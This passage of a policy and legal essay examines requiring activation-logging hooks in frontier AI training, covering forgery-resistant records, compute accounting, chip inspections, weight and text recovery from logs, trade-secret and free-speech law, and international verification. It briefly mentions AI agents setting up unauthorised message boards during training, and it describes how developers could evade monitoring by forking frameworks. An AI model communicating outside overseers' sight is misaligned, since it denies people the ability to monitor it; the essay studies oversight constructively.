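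Some precautions would make forgery harder. Developers could commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know what weights will result. They could also generate the initial weights from a public formula, so that they couldn't present the second half of a long run as a separate, shorter one. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret.

Committing to the data in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its training text during training. The developer would have to commit to each batch as soon as it existed. Inspectors would particularly want to verify this stage, because that is when the OpenAI agents' unauthorised message boards appeared.

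### Was there another run?

Even a perfect transcript of one training run cannot rule out a second, secret run. To check for one, inspectors can add up the chip-hours used for known work and compare the total with what all of the developer's chips could have supplied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. Over 90 days, the developer with 60,000 chips has about 130 million chip-hours. If it can account for 108 million, the remaining 22 million would be enough for a secret run about a fifth the size of the declared one.

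Physical inspections can test those accounts. An inspector confirms a chip's serial number, collects the hashes stored by its firmware and looks for signs of tampering. A chip's owner can defeat its digital protections with enough time and equipment, but Shavit argues that most such attacks leave physical damage that an inspection would reveal.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. For a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, Shavit estimated that about 60 random inspections a year among 100,000 chips would give a 90% chance of catching the run. A run about a thirteenth of that size would require 771. These estimates assume that each chip saves a hash every ten days on average and that the inspectors have a complete list of chips.

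Sensors outside the chip could provide another check. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current drawn by an AI chip for 23.4 hours. A monitor fitted only to recordings of idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was secretly used for training, even when the operator tried to disguise the training.

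The monitor depends on the operator recording normal work honestly. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor may miss later training without showing any sign of a fault. Kimpson's test also checked only whether the monitor could detect that a chip was training, not whether it could distinguish a declared training run from an undeclared one. An inspector would need to make that distinction for chips that the developer openly uses for training.

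### How ready is the technology?

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance on a four-point scale. These are the ratings most relevant to hooks:

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| A register of advanced chips | Near-term |
| Attestation robust enough for regulators | Needs research and development |
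| Proof of training, including transcript checks | Needs research and development |
| Tamper-resistant meters on the chip | Needs research and development; no working prototype |
| A lock that several parties must sign to start a training run | Speculative; no prototype |

NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track its calculations, but Ansari notes that they were designed for debugging and that software can access them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that current commercial AI chips have no trustworthy, tamper-evident way to monitor their use.

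Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A hook requirement that relied on them could not work fully until the early 2030s.

The 2025 review by O'Gara and colleagues lists open questions instead of ratings, including how to attest a job that runs on many chips and how to verify a dataset when each chip processes only part of it. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of research. They are more hopeful about a tamper-proof processor that sits beside the AI chip and checks what that chip does. They think a version could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips.

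They also argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A regulator that can't yet rely on attestation could send someone to the data centre.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and penalties

An inspector on site could ask an engineer to attach a hook to a running job, then watch the readings arrive. Short notice would leave the developer little time to prepare a substitute. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, the strictest of which includes short-notice visits and destructive tests on hardware samples. They consider that level as a whole not yet feasible.

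Employees may know things that no record shows, such as why a colleague turned off a hook or what the other 10,000 chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including those made under agreements between states. A secret frontier run would be hard to hide from everyone who worked on it, but only one or two people might know about a single changed setting, so whistleblowers are a less reliable safeguard against small falsifications.

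Penalties can make even imperfect checks worthwhile. Su and colleagues calculate how large a deposit a company must risk losing before cheating stops being profitable. Leaving aside false alarms, saved training costs and payment for the work, their condition becomes

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*V*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the penalty and *V* is what the company gains if it succeeds. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could gain €100 million from a false record. If it faced the EU's maximum fine of €600 million, a detection chance of just over 14% would be enough to deter it. If the gain were €1 billion, the chance would have to exceed 62%. These figures assume that the company calculates rationally and expects the full fine.

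A law could also require a senior executive to certify that the hooks ran throughout training. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases. Prosecutors wouldn't need to explain what the missing activations meant, but they would have to prove that the executive knew the certificate was false. That could be difficult if an engineer had tampered with the hooks without telling anyone.

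## What security, secrecy and free-speech objections would a requirement face?

Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required American telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks, so that they can isolate a customer's calls and pass them to the police when a court orders it. CALEA is probably the closest American precedent for a hook requirement, because companies must build the access before anyone asks to use it. Security researchers have long objected that criminals and foreign spies could use the same access.

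### Did intruders exploit the wiretapping systems?

Between August 2004 and March 2005, unknown intruders listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. They used interception functions that had arrived in Vodafone's switches with a software upgrade from the manufacturer, Ericsson. Vodafone had not bought the companion program that operators use to order legal taps and keep a record of them. The intruders planted hidden code that ran the interception functions directly and sent copies of the calls to prepaid phones. An update by the intruders then caused text messages to fail, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers found the code and told Vodafone in March 2005.

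The American evidence is less clear. In 2024, investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. According to the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, the hackers stole call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. The agencies' statement does not establish that the hackers entered through the interfaces CALEA requires or used them to start their own taps.

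A hook in a training cluster would give an intruder less new power than the Greek switches did. The Greek intruders relied on complicated functions that Ericsson had already written. Someone with enough control of a training machine to use an official hook could usually add their own with a line of code, or copy the weights.

The danger grows if the law also creates a permanent outside connection, a large store of records, or a single official program that every frontier developer must run. With an official program, one corrupted update could compromise every developer. A law can avoid these features by letting developers write their own hooks and having inspectors work on site. CALEA similarly bars police from dictating the design of a carrier's equipment, and it allows a tap on the carrier's premises to start only when one of the carrier's employees takes action. But AI developers would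 then control the hook code, so inspectors would still need to check its readings against a training transcript.

### What could a thief learn from activations?

Stolen weights are usually more useful to a thief than stolen activations. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model and train away its safeguards, while one layer's activations on a sample of texts are not a working copy of the model.

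A detailed enough log can give the weights away, however. If the log contains both a layer's input *a* and its output *z* = *Wa* for enough different tokens, a thief can put the inputs side by side in a square table *A* and the outputs in a table *Z*, then calculate the weights as

*W* = *ZA*⁻¹.

For a layer with 16,384 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this takes at least 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words of text. At two bytes per number, the readings would fill about 1.1 gigabytes. The thief would need more tokens in practice, because the log rounds its numbers and some inputs resemble each other. The calculation also requires readings from both sides of the same multiplication, so a log of every tenth layer's output would not be enough, because many other steps come between those readings.

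*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that use deep access to recover internal parameters and, in some cases, weights. Even the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens can reveal its size. If a model calculates scores for 100,000 possible next tokens from an internal list of 16,384 numbers, the scores can vary in only 16,384 independent ways, and an attacker who collects enough of them can work out the length of the list. Summary statistics for each layer also reveal the number of layers.

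Saved weights would be the most valuable target among the records kept for inspectors. Each checkpoint saved during training is a version of the model, and the last few may be nearly as capable as the finished one. A law that makes developers keep checkpoints should require them to protect those files as carefully as they protect the final weights.

### Safeguards for inspectors' access

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can probably manage the risks of outside access with precautions that other industries already use:

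- Technical: evaluators work through an API, so the weights stay on the developer's servers. Their accounts expire automatically and show only what their task requires. An audit trail records who connected and what they did.
- Legal: evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and agree to written rules for the work.
- Physical: evaluators read sensitive documents in rooms on site, with escorts and background checks. Devices from outside the company may not connect to a wireless network.

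An API that returns raw activations from both sides of a layer would still let a dishonest evaluator calculate that layer's weights. Inspectors could more safely submit a probe and receive only its scores, or examine the raw activations on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

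The audit trail also needs a neutral keeper, since a developer could use it to learn what the inspectors suspected.

These precautions take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that some companies may lack experienced people. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest full white-box access mainly for models with a large jump in capability, for release decisions that depend on the results, and for cases where privacy-preserving tools can support it. Those tools include secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs, which probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

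### Can activations reveal private text?

Companies cannot make a log anonymous by deleting the text and keeping the activations. Someone who has the model's weights can often recover the text one token at a time, starting with the first. For each position, they calculate the activations that every token in the vocabulary would produce and choose the token whose activations best match the log.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, recovering a 500-token prompt from its activations would take at most 64 million trials, which would cost about $150 at the speed and price assumed for the hypothetical training run. Regulators should therefore treat activations like the text itself.

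This matters most when the text comes from users. Conversations with a chatbot can include medical questions, family disputes and business plans, and developers may train on some of them. EU data protection law would limit how long a company could keep such records and what it could use them for. Inspectors can avoid much of the problem by running their own test prompts, but not if they're investigating something the model did to a real user.

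### When does inspection take a trade secret?

Developers would also object that logs reveal trade secrets, such as a model's architecture and the choice of training data. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets.

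Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to register its pesticides. It objected when the agency planned to disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court divided the data by date:

- Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company marked as secret. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
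- After that, the law openly described how the agency could use and disclose data. Monsanto could accept those terms in exchange for registration, so there was no taking.

Where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not block the disclosure. The case suggests that a law requiring hooks should state in advance who may see the records and for what purpose.

Developers could reply that permission to sell software is not a special favour from the government. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about selling raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston also struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. But confidential inspection takes much less from a company than the measures in those cases, where raisin growers had to hand over part of their crop and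 tobacco companies faced publication of their recipes.

A more recent case supports the regulators. Oregon requires drug makers to report on large price increases and can publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. By their trade association's count, the companies had marked more than 10,500 items as trade secrets by December 2023. Oregon had published none of them as of August 2025. Judge Koh (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, rejected the industry's claim that any such publication would be an unconstitutional taking. The court considered the economic impact, the companies' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The one judge who partly dissented agreed on this point.

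### xAI's challenge to California

The first big test for AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind their generative AI systems, covering 12 topics such as the datasets' sources and whether they contain personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

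Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the takings claim failed because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough. He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). A developer resisting hooks on these grounds may therefore have to tell the court, under seal, which readings would reveal which secret.

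The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force while the lower court waits for the ruling. xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California replies that the company has not yet named a specific secret it would have to publish.

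A hook requirement would reach much deeper into a model than AB 2013 does, but the records need not be public. California's SB 53 already takes a similar approach by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The Institute for Law and AI describes those provisions as a "safety valve" that can reduce the risk of takings claims, although they may undercut some of the aims of transparency.

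### Can inspectors arrive without a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that made hotels keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail for up to six months.

The hotels objected to the inspections, not to the duty to keep the records. The Court agreed, by five votes to four, that a hotel must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. An administrative subpoena, which the hotel could contest before a judge, would have been enough. Officers who feared that someone would alter the register could guard it until the review.

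The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections more freely in "closely regulated" industries, but it has recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. Frontier AI lacks their long history of regulation, so an American law that let officials attach hooks whenever they liked would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

Surprise visits would still be possible. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court required workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant if an employer refused entry, but it let them apply without notifying the employer. They didn't need evidence of a particular violation if they had chosen the site under a neutral plan. AI inspectors could use the same procedure, for example by selecting developers or training runs at random.

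### Confidentiality in the EU

European law deals with secrecy mainly by restricting what officials do after they obtain information. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs.

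The EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities in the public interest. A developer therefore cannot refuse an evaluation simply because its architecture is secret, but it can challenge a request that exceeds what the evaluation needs. The case for deleting collected data is strongest for raw activations that inspectors have already reduced to probe scores.

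### Is an order to write code compelled speech?

Developers in the United States could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without a government licence. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also recognised that the government may have an interest in what code does. Both cases concerned restrictions on publishing code, whereas a hook requirement would order developers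 to write it.

In 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the order compelled speech by forcing it to express, in code, a view it rejected about the security of its products. The government replied that it wanted the software for its function and that any effect on speech was incidental. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no court ruled on Apple's argument.

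The government's position seems stronger for hooks, because a hook copies numbers and conveys no opinion to the public, and programmers would write it once for a general regulatory purpose. Courts usually allow rules aimed at what software does if the rules serve a substantial government interest and don't restrict much more speech than necessary. Telecom carriers already write software for wiretapping, and car makers for diagnostics, because the law requires those functions. A law that dictated exact lines of code would be easier to attack than one that let developers write their own.

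### Facts and opinions

Reporting duties are more exposed than the code itself, because they make a company communicate something. American courts apply one of three tests:

- Strict scrutiny: the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts normally apply this when the government forces someone to express a message.
- Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980): the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. This applies to much commercial speech.
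- The *Zauderer* test (1985): the government may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the duty is reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome.

A Ninth Circuit ruling of 9 November 2026 shows how much the choice of free-speech test matters. Business groups had asked the court to block two California climate laws for large companies. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court treated these disclosures as factual commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

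The court found two other duties probably unconstitutional. One required companies to report emissions by suppliers and customers, which the court considered too remote from the companies' own operations. The other required reports on climate-related financial risk, which the court thought would involve "subjective ideological assessments". The judges were divided, and they ruled only on which claims are likely to succeed.

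By this reasoning, a developer's training loss, the hashes of its checkpoints, the error rate of a named probe on named prompts and the probe's score of 0.91 on a transcript are all facts about the developer's own operations. A law would be much harder to defend if it made the developer publish a disputed interpretation, such as "The model intended to deceive the user", or assess whether a model's values were good for society.

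Keeping the reports confidential helps against a takings claim but could weaken the argument that the requirement compels only commercial speech. Courts often classify a disclosure as commercial speech because it informs buyers or investors, and a secret report to a regulator informs neither. Judge Bernal's reasoning about AB 2013, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length, relied on the law's value to people choosing between models.

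Two other appeals courts have applied little or no First Amendment scrutiny to requirements to file factual reports that go only to an agency, such as tax forms and investment managers' lists of holdings. Judge Koh found "compelling reasons" to follow them but treated the Oregon case as a commercial speech case. But confidentiality alone doesn't protect a requirement to express opinions from strict scrutiny. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied that standard to a requirement that websites assess, in confidential reports, whether their content might harm children.

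The government would also need evidence that its rule works. In the climate case, the judges relied on studies in which companies cut emissions by about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. To defend hooks, a regulator could cite tests by Goyal and colleagues in which one internal layer made familiar kinds of lies easier to detect. A duty to report every activation from training would be harder to defend, because inspectors could not interpret most activations and could recompute many from saved weights.

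### Which duties would survive?

The Supreme Court may soon change these tests. The drug makers have asked it to review the Oregon ruling. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026), their petition raises both the speech test for reports to the government and the protection of trade secrets in highly regulated industries. xAI (2026) filed a supporting brief arguing that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that on 22 June the Court asked the federal government whether to take the case.

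If the drug makers win on both points, a duty to report regularly to an agency would be most at risk. A duty to keep checkpoints and basic logs would probably survive, because it doesn't require a developer to tell anyone anything. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records of their customers' transactions. Inspectability should also be safe, because the inspectors would take the readings themselves, as long as the developer can contest a demand or the inspectors have a warrant.

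Even under current law, courts would probably block a requirement that allowed inspections on demand with no chance of review, or one that made developers publish opinions about a model's intentions. Requiring them to publish detailed activations could also lead to large compensation claims. No constitutional rule clearly forbids a permanent live feed of activations from every developer to a government database, but it would be the worst option for security because a single break-in could expose users' conversations and parts of several companies' models.

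## Could one jurisdiction's rule bind developers elsewhere?

Since 1991, the United States has restricted shrimp imports from countries whose fishing fleets endanger sea turtles. To keep selling there, foreign fleets generally had to fit their nets with turtle excluder devices, grids that guide turtles to an opening. American law did not govern foreign trawlers in the Indian Ocean, but the United States could refuse to import their shrimp. A regulator could similarly bar a company from selling a model in its market unless the company had trained it with introspection hooks, wherever the training took place.

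Four Asian countries challenged the shrimp rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the rule's purpose but found that the United States had applied it unfairly, partly by insisting that other countries adopt essentially the same programme. The United States then agreed to accept any programme that was comparably effective, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised version in 2001. A hook requirement would likewise be easier to defend if it accepted equivalent records from abroad.

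The threat of losing a market can even get inspectors into a country that has kept them out. For more than a decade, China prevented American inspectors from checking the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to end trading in those companies' shares after three years without inspections. China agreed to allow inspections in August 2022, and American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong with what their agency called complete access.

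The EU had less success with airlines. In 2012 it began charging them for the emissions of whole flights to and from Europe. Its highest court had approved the charge because the airlines chose to land there. But China told its airlines not to comply, Congress authorised the US government to bar US airlines from complying, and the EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights. A lawful hook requirement could fail in the same way if several large countries resisted it together.

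### What can the EU reach?

The EU AI Act already sets one condition that covers models trained abroad. Companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and under Recital 106 this applies wherever the model was trained.

A hook requirement would be harder to fit into the EU AI Act. *Article 2* exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which would seem to include most training. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption in similar terms. EU lawmakers could narrow the exemption or make the rule a condition of sale. Under the second option, a company could train however it liked, but it could sell the model in the EU only if it had kept the required records from the first day of training.

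*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Recital 97 suggests a narrow reading, because it excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

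Suppose a Californian company trains a model and uses it only to manage its own offices. The EU almost certainly can't require hooks in that model. If the company instead uses the model to build a successor that it sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that the first model was essential to the product, but that argument fails if the successor never reaches Europe.

The EU may also find it hard to punish a company that has no assets there. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. Courts rarely collect fines for foreign governments, so the EU's main sanction against such a developer would be to keep its model off the EU market.

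Some developers might leave the market voluntarily. Meta, for example, has withheld licences for some of its Llama models from companies based in the EU. According to guidelines the Commission published in 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes responsible for the model. The company could attach hooks to the finished weights, but it would have no records of the training.

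A developer's own government can block an inspection too. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. The United States has restricted access for other reasons. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive blocking non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. If a similar order were in force during an EU evaluation, the developer might have to break either American or European law.

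### Forks and private frameworks

A government might hope to avoid these problems by putting hooks into the software that developers everywhere use. If PyTorch always recorded activations, a company in any country would get the hooks when it installed the framework. But PyTorch is open source, and a developer that didn't want the hooks could make its own version, known as a fork:

1. It copies the public code.
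2. It finds the functions that record activations and deletes them, along with any check that they are present.
3. It builds the framework from the edited code and trains with that version.
4. When PyTorch publishes an improvement, it copies the improvement and leaves the hooks out.

The developer could also keep using a version from before the rule. Programmers already do something similar with Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. A volunteer project called VSCodium builds the editor from Microsoft's public code with usage reporting to the company turned off. Frontier developers have far more engineers than VSCodium and would have a stronger motive.

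Many large developers have also built their own training software. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with HAI-LLM, a framework its engineers wrote from scratch.

China also has public alternatives. Baidu released PaddlePaddle in 2016 and used it to train its ERNIE 4.5 models. Huawei released MindSpore in 2020 and designed it to work closely with its own Ascend chips. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore. Chinese developers who distrusted hooks in an American framework could therefore switch to PaddlePaddle or MindSpore, although moving a large training system takes a lot of engineering work.

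### What does the law ask of open-source maintainers?

EU lawmakers faced a similar choice when they wrote the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices. They put the main duties on manufacturers, the companies that sell products under their own names. A manufacturer must assess security risks, fix vulnerabilities and check the open-source components it uses. Serious breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

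The act created a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation would probably qualify. A steward must:

- write a cybersecurity policy and document it;
- cooperate with the authorities when they ask;
- report certain vulnerabilities and security incidents, as far as it is involved in development.

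Stewards don't have to certify that the software meets the act's security requirements, and authorities cannot fine them for any breach of the act. People who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the act.

Lawmakers could copy this division. They might ask a steward to document how hooks work in its framework and to report bugs that silently disable them. The developer would be responsible for running the hooks. A heavier duty on maintainers would give them a reason to move the project abroad, and everyone who already had a copy of the code would still have it.

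### Trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit what a government can demand to see before it lets foreign software into the country. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, bars a government from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling software from another member country. But a regulator may require a company to "preserve and make available" the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure.

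A rule that made every Canadian developer file its training code in Washington before selling a model would probably break this clause. An order to keep the code and show it to inspectors investigating a particular training run would fit the exception. The clause is less likely to cover activations, because they are numbers the code produces, although a developer might argue that detailed readings of them reveal its algorithm.

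The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that Britain joined in 2024, has a similar ban in Article 14.17. It covers only mass-market software, so it may not apply to a private training framework. It also lets a government require source code changes, such as added hooks, that are necessary to comply with its laws, as long as those laws are consistent with the agreement. The article lacks the USMCA's explicit exception for investigations, so a government that wanted to read the code would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

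Neither agreement includes the EU or China, and the United States is not in the CPTPP. An American developer therefore can't use either one to resist the European Commission. The US government has also become less enthusiastic about such clauses. In October 2023 it withdrew support for one in WTO talks on digital trade, saying it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies.

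The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade has much wider membership. Article 2.8 requires governments to base technical regulations on performance rather than design "wherever appropriate". A rule requiring a particular hook in every layer would therefore be easier to challenge than a rule requiring that inspectors be able to obtain each layer's activations. Under Article 2.2, a regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. A foreign government could therefore argue that saved weights would give inspectors the same evidence at a lower cost.

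This agreement may not cover AI models. It applies to goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, for which the WTO has separate and generally looser rules. The EU did notify its draft AI Act under the agreement in 2021, so it evidently thought at least part of the act might qualify. Enforcement is weak in any case, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, and a government that loses a dispute can often stall by appealing to it. Trade law is therefore more likely to influence how a government drafts a hook requirement than to prevent one.

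### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20 chip

A dispute over NVIDIA's H20 AI chip gives some idea of how a government might react to monitoring equipment that a rival required. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after NVIDIA announced that Washington would let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip.

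The Chinese regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where such chips are. The bill was still a proposal, and the regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a tracking function.

NVIDIA denied the allegation. In a statement published on 5 August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers could exploit any secret or compulsory control built into a chip. As a warning, he cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and planned to hold the keys to. Researchers soon found flaws in it, and the project failed. Reber did not object to software for diagnosing faults and monitoring performance if the user knew about it and agreed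 to it.

That standard would allow hooks that a developer installs and controls, but not ones that a foreign government could turn on remotely. NVIDIA's later conduct fits this distinction. In December 2025 it presented software that customers can choose to install to monitor its chips.

Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. Security may not have been their only motive, because Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Still, a bill in Congress was enough to make the chip suspect. If American law required hooks in PyTorch or in NVIDIA's CUDA software, Chinese regulators would probably treat them as surveillance tools. Hooks in PyTorch would be easier to defend because anyone can read PyTorch's code.

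### Could states check each other?

Governments could instead agree on a common rule and verify each other's compliance. A partial precedent is START I, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. Missiles broadcast measurements from their internal instruments during test flights, and the treaty generally required each side to leave those broadcasts unencrypted. Each side also had to give the other recordings of the broadcasts and the information needed to interpret them.

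Rival states have exchanged measurements taken inside their missiles during test flights, even though missiles are among their most sensitive technology. Each state could detect the other's test flights with its own radars and satellites, and both knew what the measurements meant. But a state can't count on detecting another's training runs this way, and there is no agreed interpretation of most activations.

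Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four parts. Inspectors would have to establish:

1. that the declared training really produced the declared model;
2. that the model has the properties the agreement requires;
3. that the known data centres did no undeclared work;
4. that no large data centre or collection of chips is hidden.

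Hooks would help mainly with the second part. A state could provide excellent readings from a declared model while training another one somewhere else.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking, so one can detect what another misses. The table combines their assessment with Ansari's and with Scher and Thiergart's.

| Method | When states could use it | Main difficulty |
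|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Immediately | The state must let them in |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | With little preparation | Staff may be loyal to the state or lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Possibly now, without the other side's consent | Other states can't easily check the findings |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | After more research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
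| Power sensors, combined with repeating some of the training | After more research | Both sides must trust the machines that repeat the training |
| Security features inside the chips | After six to eight years or more for the most important ones | States may have to replace insecure chips |

The estimate for chips comes from Ansari, who warns that it leaves little margin. A rule about chip design is easiest to impose while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. That advantage erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

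Ansari considers a backdoor that a state adds during design or manufacture a more serious threat than tampering with individual chips, which would be impractical on a large scale. Chinese officials alleged a similar backdoor in the H20, so a verification chip from either the United States or China would immediately face the same suspicion.

Hidden training is also becoming easier to split across sites. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, and in one project the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models are tiny by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to the largest runs. But Scher and Thiergart expect that a cheating state would split its training among many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips.

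Checks on deployed models have a similar weakness. *Beyond Training* found that 15 of 20 methods for governing them could build on technology already in commercial use, but rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Diplomats are not yet choosing among these methods. The American and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed that month that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. A new "Super Intelligence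 Dialogue" was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The incident channel could carry a warning about a dangerous model, but it gives neither side a right to inspect one.

Countries could make some progress without a treaty. Ansari suggests copying the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common standards against money laundering and review how well each one applies them. For hooks, each government would inspect its own developers, and officials from other countries would review its methods without needing to see a model's activations. This could work among allies, but rivals would have little reason to believe each other's reports.

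Jurisdictions would also have to agree on the common standards first. CSIS finds that American states and the EU increasingly agree that developers should assess risks, reduce them and publish a safety framework. They still disagree about which models to cover and whether to require outside evaluations.

### What would one uncovered developer mean?

A developer outside the rule could be only a few months behind the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models available to the public. For each open model, Raschka looked for the date when a closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks.

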